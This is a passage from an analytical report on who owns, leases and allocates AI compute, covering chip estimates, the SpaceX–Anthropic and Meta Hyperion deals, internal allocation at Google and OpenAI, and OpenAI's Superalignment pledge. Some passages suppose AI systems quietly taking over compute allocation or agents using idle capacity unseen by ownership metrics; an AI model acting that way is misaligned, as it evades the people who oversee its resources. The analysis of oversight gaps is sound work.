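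Both guesses come from comparing Google with other companies. The cloud half contained perhaps 2 million H100e at most. Epoch AI believes that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used under 1 million H100e for all its inference, so Gemini's business customers probably used less than half of the cloud chips. The best evidence for the other half is an item in Alphabet's accounts that mostly covers shared AI research. It came to almost $17 billion in 2025, nearly 90 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development. Google also pays less for its own chips than OpenAI pays to rent them, which suggests that DeepMind had at least a comparable amount of research compute to OpenAI.

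Some of the evidence conflicts. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40 percent of all Google's compute, which would all come from the half that doesn't go to cloud. Adding the chips that run Gemini for consumers could use up the rest of that half, leaving nothing for advertising, video recommendations or search. Either at least one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

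Outsiders know less about how Google divides its chips than about how many it has running. If Google had exactly 3.42 million H100e running, DeepMind's share could be between 32 and 67 percent, or 1.1 to 2.3 million H100e. If DeepMind's share were exactly 46 percent, uncertainty about the number of running chips would give a narrower range of 1.2 to 2.1 million.

By the median estimates, Google owned 4.98 million H100e, of which about 1.6 million weren't running yet. Cloud customers, including Anthropic, used about 1.1 million for purposes other than Gemini. The users dataset also counts some of these chips under Anthropic. DeepMind had about 1.6 million, and Google's other internal uses took about 0.7 million. Using Google's holdings to measure DeepMind's compute would overstate it by a factor of about three.

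Meta's chips divide in a similar way, though there is less evidence for the split. Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which 1.72 million were running. Epoch AI assigns 52 percent of the running chips to Meta Superintelligence Labs, with an interval of 33 to 81 percent, and most of the rest to the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. A small amount of rented compute brings the lab's total to about 1 million H100e. The 52 percent estimate relies partly on offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls it "vibe-sy." Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but that business includes more than AI, so the statement doesn't establish how the AI chips were divided.

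### Territory, provider and chip maker

Epoch AI's datasets sort chips by company, but governments often care more about which country a chip belongs to. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, uses three ways to decide this: the territory where the data center stands, the nationality of the company that owns the data center, and the nationality of the company that made the chips. The paper covers nine public cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 percent of the global market.

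ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine providers had 225 cloud regions, meaning clusters of large, connected data centers, and that 132 of them contained AI chips. These 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had chips suitable only for inference. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

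On this count, Europe looks about as well supplied as the United States, but European companies ran few of the regions. American companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development*. Foreign companies must therefore have run at least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union. Most of the chips in these regions came from a single American company, Nvidia.

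Hawkins and colleagues don't treat any of these levels as the correct one. A country that attracts foreign data centers gets a more secure supply of compute within its borders, but also has to meet their demand for electricity, water and land. Getting domestic companies to run the data centers is harder, and in Hawkins and colleagues' census only the United States, China and a few European countries have done it.

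The census counts regions, not chips, so small and enormous installations have the same weight. It also leaves out private fleets such as Meta's. Two other studies weight by size. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Imports* used customs records and domestic production figures to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 data center projects outside the United States and finds that American companies operate 48 percent of them, weighted by investment. Together these estimates suggest that American companies have a strong position both at home and abroad, which a map of data centers would not show.

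### Why the human-owned share barely moves

To turn ownership data into a measure of human influence, one could calculate the share of compute that belongs to people:

human-owned share = Σ(*hᵢ* × *cᵢ*) ÷ Σ*cᵢ*

Here *cᵢ* is the compute of owner *i*, and *hᵢ* is the fraction of that owner that ultimately belongs to people. The named owners in the dataset are companies whose shareholders are people or institutions, such as pension funds, that invest on people's behalf. Government laboratories have no shareholders, but people run them for the public, so it seems reasonable to count them as human-owned too. Every *hᵢ* is then close to 1, and if every *hᵢ* were exactly 1, the share would be 100 percent whatever the values of *cᵢ*.

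The share was therefore close to 100 percent both in early 2024 and at the end of 2025. Over that period, the hyperscalers' part of the total rose by eight percentage points and OpenAI's compute grew several times over, but the indicator reflected neither change.

The ownership estimate also wouldn't change if AI took over decisions about how compute is allocated. If an AI system took over the division of Google's compute and raised DeepMind's share from 46 to 67 percent, DeepMind would gain about 700,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's entire supply at the end of 2025. Google would still own 4.98 million H100e, just as people still owned the whole imaginary cluster after AI agents took over its experiments.

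The same point can be put in terms of probability. How much an observation should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under the other:

new odds = old odds × [P(share near 100% if people decide) ÷ P(share near 100% if AI decides)]

As long as the law doesn't let AI systems own companies, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is their ratio. Someone who put the odds at four to one that people were making the important decisions would still put them at about four to one after seeing the figure.

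A fair argument for recording the human-owned share of compute is that a fall would be important news if AI systems ever began to hold property, as Assadi proposes. But the share would be a slow warning. AI systems would have to own a million H100e out of a total of 20 million, more than CoreWeave's whole fleet, before the human-owned share fell to 95 percent. The legal change that let AI systems own chips would be public long before then. The datasets also identify only the companies that own chips, so somebody would have to trace the shareholders separately.

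Counting users is somewhat better than counting owners, because a chip's user is closer to deciding what it does. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. SpaceX still owned the chips, so the ownership count didn't change, but in a count of users the chips moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic. Both companies have human shareholders, so a human-used share built from the same data would be just as flat as the human-owned share. It also wouldn't show who inside Anthropic started or approved the new work.

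The data on users are also too imprecise to detect many changes within a single company. The hypothetical increase in DeepMind's share to 67 percent is at the edge of the range that Epoch AI already considers plausible, so if it had happened in 2025, the published estimates might be the same as they are now.

### Concentration, location and leverage

Ownership counts are much better at showing how concentrated compute is. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so a few boards and chief executives decide how most of it is first divided, regardless of who or what decides later. If their share rose to 90 percent, the ownership data would show it fairly reliably, since the estimates depend on public revenue and large purchases that are hard to hide.

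Concentration among owners can differ from concentration among users. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total each year, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. If they kept renting, the list of owners might hardly change. Some developers are also starting to buy chips. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, and Epoch AI expects these to make up 10 to 20 percent of TPU production in 2026. Counting every TPU as Google's would therefore be a mistake from 2026 on.

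Counts of AI chips by country show which governments could intervene, and how. A government can inspect a data center on its territory or cut off its electricity. It can also give orders to companies based in its country, even when their data centers are elsewhere. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* argues that this gives the United States a way to regulate chips that have already left the country, which export controls can no longer stop. The government of the chipmaker's country can block future sales.

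US export controls changed who supplied China with AI compute, but smugglers may have brought in more Nvidia compute than official sellers did. After the United States tightened its controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, official exports paused, and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute. But Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Its median estimate for all the Nvidia compute that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022 is 400,000 H100e.

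Owners also have leverage over the companies that lease their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used nearly 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. Almost all of it belonged to a handful of suppliers, and neither company could have replaced a large supplier quickly. The ownership data show who those suppliers are and roughly how much compute they own. The terms of the lease determine whether a supplier could withdraw the chips or object to how they are used.

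## Contracts and financing that separate the owner from the user

Leases for AI compute are mostly private, but SpaceX and Anthropic had to disclose some of theirs when they sold shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX owns the Colossus data centers in Memphis, where Anthropic is a tenant. The prospectuses both companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are among the best public evidence of what a tenant gets and what the owner keeps.

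### What a tenant gets

A large tenant usually wants reserved capacity, meaning chips the owner sets aside for that tenant alone. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 on this basis. It is also the only or main user of an Amazon campus in Indiana, which had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Amazon owns those chips, but Anthropic decides how to use most or all of them.

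The owner may have no claim on what the tenant makes. Google also rents chips from SpaceX, and Google keeps the rights to its AI models and data under that agreement, according to a SpaceX filing reposted on the forum Free Republic (SmokingJoe, 2026, *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*).

In return, the tenant often accepts take-or-pay terms and owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. On such terms, Anthropic has committed to pay at least about $121 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. By contrast, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

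Take-or-pay terms affect who decides what the chips do. Years in advance, Anthropic's leaders approved $276.2 billion of compute without approving any particular workload. Because the company owes the money whether or not it uses the chips, leaving one idle saves almost nothing, so anyone who can launch jobs, including an AI agent, always has a reason to use spare capacity.

Some contracts also set a customer's priority. Amazon rents spare machines at a discount in a tier called Spot, but can take them back with two minutes' notice. Much less is public about priority and resale in the largest AI leases. SpaceX did not file its agreements with Anthropic, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic may sublet idle chips or whose jobs would take priority in a shortage.

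### SpaceX and Google as landlords to their rivals

SpaceX leased its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Grok, made by SpaceX's AI division. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave two reasons in posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He had met senior Anthropic staff and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude "good for humanity," and SpaceX had already moved its own training to Colossus 2. Technical problems may also have been a reason. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers.

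The terms changed within months. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared SpaceX's June prospectus with the one Anthropic filed in October.

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the leases run into 2029 | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January and March 2027 |
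| Earliest end after 90 days' notice | Early November 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

The October column has two dates because the two main agreements have different initial periods. Many reports described the original deal as a three-year lease, whereas Musk called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that SpaceX's May filing didn't mention six months. But under the terms in the June prospectus, either side could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months, so the lease is guaranteed for about six months and lasts three years if nobody gives notice.

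The headline total of $120.5 billion is a poor guide to how long Anthropic will control the chips. Six months at the new full rate, from December 2026 to the end of May 2027, would cost less than $19 billion. Most of the total would fall due only after both sides had the chance to leave the contract.

Google is both a supplier and a customer in this market. It agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, and from 2027 either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Google could also have withdrawn if SpaceX had failed to deliver the chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that Musk said in late November that Google wanted more computing capacity.

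Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic, which competes directly with Google's Gemini models. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* describes a deal for five gigawatts of capacity over five years, with access to up to a million of the latest chips. Google's own researchers were competing for the remaining capacity. As part of the deal, Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and can make $30 billion of that depend on revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

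In both cases, the owner made a very large decision by choosing the tenant, before the tenant ran any jobs. The owner leased a competitor chips that its own AI lab might have used, and it can reverse that decision only on the terms of the lease.

### Who owns, funds and runs Hyperion

Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is developing in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, own 80 percent of the joint venture behind it, and Meta owns the other 20 percent (Meta, 2025). The partners agreed to share about $27 billion of development costs in the same proportion. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash at the start. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion from the venture.

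Much of the money comes from lenders. Blue Owl arranged to raise part of its capital by selling bonds to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and others. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds, according to Fortune (2025). The blogger findvalue23 explains in *Study* that Beignet issued the bonds and will own Laidley, the company that will own the finished campus.

Meta manages the construction and the property, and it has leased every building on the campus. As the only tenant, it will choose the workloads. Meta's announcement describes no role for Blue Owl's funds or the bondholders in that choice. The $27 billion covers buildings and power, cooling and network equipment. Meta doesn't list chips among the costs, so it will presumably install its own. If it does, a count of chip owners would attribute the computing capacity to Meta, while a register of data center owners would attribute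 most of the site to Blue Owl's funds.

The leases begin in June 2029 and can run for five periods of four years. Meta may leave at the end of any period, but it guarantees part of the campus's value for the first 16 years, which covers every possible exit before the full 20 years are up. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little, it may have to pay the venture a capped sum. Findvalue23 adds that Meta must pay full rent even if construction is late, in exchange for later credits, and must cover costs above 105 percent of the budget. These terms put Blue Owl's investors in much the same position as lenders, even though they own most of the venture.

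Meta accounts for the venture as a separate business that it does not control. In its 2025 annual report, quoted by the finance publication IFR, Meta denies having "the power to direct the activities that most significantly impact" the venture's economic performance. Yet Meta's maximum possible loss was $45.95 billion at the end of 2025, about 25 times the $1.83 billion at which it valued its equity in the venture, according to Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs*.

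The accounting test for control depends on who can most affect the venture's profits, and Meta's choice of training runs in a building it has already leased may hardly affect them. Meta can therefore lack control of Hyperion in the accounting sense and still decide everything the computers there do.

### Chips a developer uses but cannot redirect

The user of the chips is harder to identify when a cloud company serves a developer's model. Suppose a business sends a request to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI trained the model, Microsoft owns the chips and runs the service, and the business started the job. If requests dwindle, Microsoft can put the chips to another use, but OpenAI can't simply reassign them to its own research.

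Epoch AI's high estimate is that about 430,000 H100e served OpenAI's models in this way at the end of 2025. Before 2026, OpenAI booked 20 percent of the revenue from such services and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI reports that the companies renegotiated in April 2026 and OpenAI now gets no share of that revenue. The case for counting the chips as OpenAI's is therefore much weaker.

Anthropic does pay for the equivalent chips. It books all the revenue and gives its cloud partners a share, reportedly $360 million in 2025, or 8 percent of Anthropic's revenue. Paying for the chips gives Anthropic a better claim to be their user, but it may still be unable to reassign them. An estimate of a developer's research capacity should exclude such chips, while an estimate of how much compute its models occupy should include them.

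### How owners get control back

Owners can fairly argue that they give up control only temporarily. They regain it when a lease ends, and may regain it earlier if a tenant defaults or breaks the rules of the service. SpaceX made part of this argument when SEC staff asked why it hadn't filed its agreements with Anthropic. Its lawyers said that the capacity could "easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models, and that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

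In May, Musk said that SpaceX might want the chips back if compute became "super tight," according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. In November, after reports that Anthropic might leave in mid-2027, he replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back but that the opposite might happen, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

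A right to end a lease gives an owner little control over particular workloads. If Anthropic started a two-month training run on the day it received notice, the run would finish a month before the lease ended. Ending the lease would also be expensive for SpaceX. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX would have to find new tenants or solve the technical problems that reportedly made Colossus 1 hard to use. Still, the right can give the owner influence over a tenant that needs the chips, much as Hart and Moore's yacht owner influences the chef without giving an order.

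Blue Owl's funds have a weaker right at Hyperion because Meta has the option to extend the leases. The venture gets the buildings back early only if Meta declines to renew or a lease terminates for some other reason. The venture would then probably have to find a tenant with chips.

A default does not necessarily return the chips to their owner immediately either. Broadcom, which leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest but that notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13 percent, so at least one remedy for a breach is a higher interest rate. On $1 billion of rent, the first year's interest would rise from about $90 million to about $130 million, before compounding.

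In a post about the lease, Musk also claimed that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Fortune (2026) notes that this clause was not in the press release. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Such a clause would matter less after the initial period, when SpaceX could use its ordinary right to terminate the lease by giving notice, without alleging harm.

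Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers. In September 2025 Microsoft enforced its terms of service against a powerful customer, disabling some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. It acted only after *The Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had not looked at the customer's data during its review.

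No comparable case is publicly known in the large leases described here. Tenants have termination rights too. Nick Patience wrote on the day Anthropic's shares began trading that the company had gained the right to end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda missed a deadline. He did not report that Anthropic had ended the contract.

### Gaps in the public record

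Contracts show who may use a data center better than chip counts do, but companies can withhold the terms that matter most. SEC rules let them redact information that they treat as confidential and that is not material to investors. Anthropic's published agreements omit the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's.

Some relationships are hard to find. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts, and identified 18 business ties. Both sides named each other in only four of them. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company that disclosed the contract, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

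Even a complete contract wouldn't show how often the parties use their rights. An owner may persuade a user to drop a project by mentioning the notice period in a private call, and the public record wouldn't show it. SpaceX and Anthropic postponed the first notice date from August to January, and that change could easily have stayed hidden too. In later reports, SpaceX mentioned only an initial period of "a number of months," and the new dates became public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

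## Reports on how companies divide compute among their own teams

Buying or leasing chips gives a company the right to use them, but its leaders still have to decide how to divide them among their own teams. They rarely publish how they do this, so outsiders depend on accounts from journalists, former employees and the executives themselves. The fullest accounts concern Google and OpenAI.

### Google's internal market and what replaced it

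Google had two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, until it merged them in 2023. DeepMind's leaders directed much of its research, while Brain's researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision. In The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg story from May 2026, former Google researchers Andrew Dai and Anna Goldie describe how Brain divided its chips. Each researcher received credits and spent them on chips at a price that rose and fell with demand.

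If 100 researchers each had 10 credits a day to spend on 500 chips, and everyone spent all their credits, a chip would cost two credits and each researcher would get five chips. Someone who borrowed the credits of three colleagues would get 20. Goldie says researchers did pool their credits, and used those of teammates who were asleep or on vacation. Under such a system, somebody has to decide how many credits to issue, but no manager has to judge each experiment.

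Individual compute allowances worked while experiments were small. Former employees say that researchers once needed far less compute for meaningful work, and a large language model now needs thousands of chips at once, which are hard to assemble from those allowances. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but according to Dai it runs short whenever the company is training a large model. Researchers who want more compute tend to pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders are more likely to support that work. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says some researchers at top labs work on language models even though they are more interested in other topics, because otherwise "you won't have any accelerators."

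A team can lose compute it has already been allocated. Dai says that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. In the imaginary cluster, the lab's leaders would be taking back the 800 chips they had granted for experiments so that they could finish the big model sooner. A researcher's quota is therefore a weaker right than an outside customer's lease, because it rests only on a superior's word rather than on a contract.

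The researchers also compete for compute with Google Search and with paying cloud customers. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion, and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the company was "compute constrained in the near term."

A shortage of compute can stop a proposal before anyone rejects it, as Dai's own project shows. While playing a board game in 2025, Dai photographed the board and asked Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could answer correctly. Dai talked to some colleagues about building a model that understood images better, quickly concluded that Google would never give the project enough compute, and left to found a startup. If Dai never filed a request, Google has no record of a refusal, and a tally like Dahl's in New Haven would miss the case. Bachrach and Baratz would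 count it as an exercise of power by whoever set the priorities.

Most of the named sources have something to gain from this account. Dai, Goldie and Ioannis Antonoglou, who thought Google was giving too little compute to the later stages of training, all left to found companies, and promising freer access to chips helps a startup recruit. Researchers who got the compute they wanted had less reason to leave or complain. Dai and Goldie both describe the credit market, but Dai is the only named source for the pause in 2024.

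Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for giving compute to the most important priorities, balancing the needs of today's customers and users against long-term research. It didn't explain who takes part in the process or what makes a priority important. Pichai has said that leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. This is compatible with the complaints, because DeepMind can get a large part of Google's compute, perhaps 46 percent by Epoch AI's estimate, while a researcher whose project is unrelated to Gemini gets very little.

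### A change of command at DeepMind

In August 2026 Google reorganized the senior roles in this process. Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) spoke to three anonymous current DeepMind engineers who thought power was moving from the lab's London office to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

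One of the engineers told Nolan that when something at Google is failing, the company's usual solution is a huge reorganization and "a reallocation of compute and priorities." This describes a general habit and doesn't establish that Google moved any chips between teams in August. All three engineers blamed the delays to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model on the company's failure to give enough priority to coding. Their complaints suggest what can go wrong when a few people set priorities for everyone. Under Brain's old system, researchers who disagreed with those priorities could have spent their own credits on coding.

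In SemiAnalysis's *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that Gemini's developers and Google Cloud used to fight over compute and that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has won. They point to Google's long-term sales to Anthropic of chips that DeepMind has no prospect of getting back. They believe that Meta and SpaceX, by contrast, rent out spare capacity on terms that let them reclaim it for their own researchers.

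The sales happened, but Kurian's victory is an inference. Kan and colleagues call it clear in one part of the article and only likely in another. SemiAnalysis also sells forecasts to investors, who pay for strong opinions. In the same article, it gave Google no chance of matching the best models again, but by December Gemini 4 was among the strongest public models. Pichai may instead have made both decisions himself, selling chips because customers paid well for them and bringing DeepMind closer because it was behind.

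### How OpenAI moves chips between research and products

In an interview that Business Insider reported in October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that senior leaders split the company's compute between research and products. Those leaders included chief executive Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who then ran the company's products. He said that the chief scientist and the head of research divide the research share, and that a small operations team moves chips from projects that are winding down to new ones.

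The split can change quickly. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator so popular that the company ran short of chips to run it. In a company video that December, Brockman recalled that leaders had decided to "take a bunch of compute from research" to serve customers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. He called this "sacrificing the future for the present." The video was partly an argument for building more data centers, so he had a motive to make the shortage sound painful, and "a bunch" does not specify how many chips were moved.

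Millions of users influenced that decision without knowing it. Each picture they requested took some compute, and the combined demand put pressure on OpenAI's leaders to find more chips. Kulveit and colleagues think people have this kind of influence over companies that need customers. But the users only requested pictures. Nobody asked them whether a picture was worth delaying an experiment, and the leaders could have limited the service instead.

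Products also lose out in the competition for compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, from September 2026, Brockman said that OpenAI had canceled Sora, its video generator, because a company so short of compute has to concentrate on fewer things. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation* that responsibility for OpenAI's compute and data centers passed a month later from Sachin Katti to Uday Ruddarraju, who had run infrastructure at xAI. The person who supplies the chips doesn't necessarily decide how they are used, and it isn't publicly known whether the change affected how OpenAI divides compute among its teams.

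### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. Leike wrote on Twitter that this was "not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

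Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received close to 20 percent of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which leaders revised every quarter.

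OpenAI researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that come up between budget meetings. The sources said that leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

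Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and some may have resented the way the team ended. But all six agreed on the main point, and Leike wrote publicly after resigning that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and stopped directing the team. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's compute depended heavily on Sutskever's standing with colleagues, even though the public promise stayed the same.

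It is hard to judge whether OpenAI broke its promise, partly because nobody had defined it. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, those readings would give the team roughly the following amounts.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
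|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 percent for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The first reading would give the team four times as much compute as the others. Under the third, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to deliver all of the compute, so it would have been on schedule even if the team had received only one unit before being disbanded.

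The phrase "secured to date" matters even more, because OpenAI's running capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2 percent of the later total. Anyone who took the promise to mean a fifth of whatever capacity OpenAI had at the time would have expected about 0.38 gigawatts by the end of 2025, more than nine times as much. "Secured" might also cover capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promise larger than 0.04 gigawatts.

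### OpenAI's reply to the Senate

In a July 2024 letter, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman then posted that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company," NDTV reported.

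The original announcement gives some support for this, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI had also folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organization, so their work may have continued under another name. However, the 2023 promise was for one problem, the control of superintelligent AI. OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safe. If that existing work also counts toward the 20 percent, the company could meet its target partly by relabeling what it would have done anyway.

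Later statements haven't made the promise easier to check. In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure matches the one in the promise by coincidence. Monitoring models for dangerous behavior is different from researching how to control much smarter ones, although Altman's broad wording might cover both. In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment" but gave no figure.

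### Influence without a vote

In all these reports, executives decide how compute is divided, and usually only a handful of them are involved. Owners are largely absent from the accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent, with employees and other investors holding the rest. No account of the image generator or the flex requests mentions investor approval. The senators could question OpenAI but could not make it reallocate any compute.

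Shareholders can still affect executives' priorities in these decisions. When OpenAI postponed its public share sale until 2027, Altman said the company wanted to handle safety concerns while still private, because it needed to be able to make decisions that were not obviously good for its shareholders. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by December 2026 executives worried about growth before the sale had told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star." Future shareholders may therefore already be influencing executives to give more chips to products that earn money. Altman's argument also suggests that more shareholder control would not always be an improvement, since investors might have given the Superalignment team even less compute than the executives did.

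Researchers who are hard to replace have more direct leverage because they can threaten to leave. Google offered Goldie more compute to stay. Goldie left anyway, co-founded a startup that raised $335 million, and says the startup has obtained about as much compute as Google offered. Goldie no longer has to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission." Few employees could raise that much money, and the threat to leave is no longer effective if AI systems learn to do the same research.

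These reports almost never give the amount of compute involved. Nobody has said how many chips OpenAI took from research in March 2025, how many Google's paused projects had been using, or how much flex compute the Superalignment team requested. Dai's description would fit a pause affecting 1 percent of Google's research compute, which would be an annoyance, or one affecting 30 percent, which would be a change of strategy.

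Companies have commercial reasons to hide such numbers, but they could publish their rules for allocating compute. Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, published its rules in October 2026. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, by Ai2's infrastructure team, explains how the team gives research projects budgets of chip time and how its software divides machines among them. Ai2 has less to lose from openness than Google or OpenAI, which compete for customers. If a company promised a team compute as a budget in such a system, the promise would at least have a definite size, and the software's records could be used to check whether the team had received it.

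## Records from the software that schedules jobs

Scheduling software records how a company uses its compute more exactly than any executive's account does. Google had used its scheduler, Borg, for over a decade when Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015) described it in *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*. The paper covers ordinary processors and memory rather than AI chips, but newer schedulers for AI training handle jobs in a similar sequence of steps.

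### From submission to a running job

A user submits a job by sending Borg a description of the program, the resources it needs and its priority. The job consists of one or more tasks, which are copies of the same program.

Google's scheduler, Borg, checks a user's quota before accepting a job and immediately rejects any job that needs more than the quota allows. Quotas typically last for months and set separate limits on processing power, memory and other resources. Teams pay more for high-priority quota than for low-priority quota. Everyone has unlimited quota at the lowest priority, so Borg accepts jobs at that priority but may leave them waiting indefinitely.

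The scheduler goes through the queue of accepted jobs from highest to lowest priority, taking turns among users at the same level so that one large job doesn't hold up everyone else. For each task, it finds the machines that have enough room, or would have enough if it removed lower-priority work, and scores each one.

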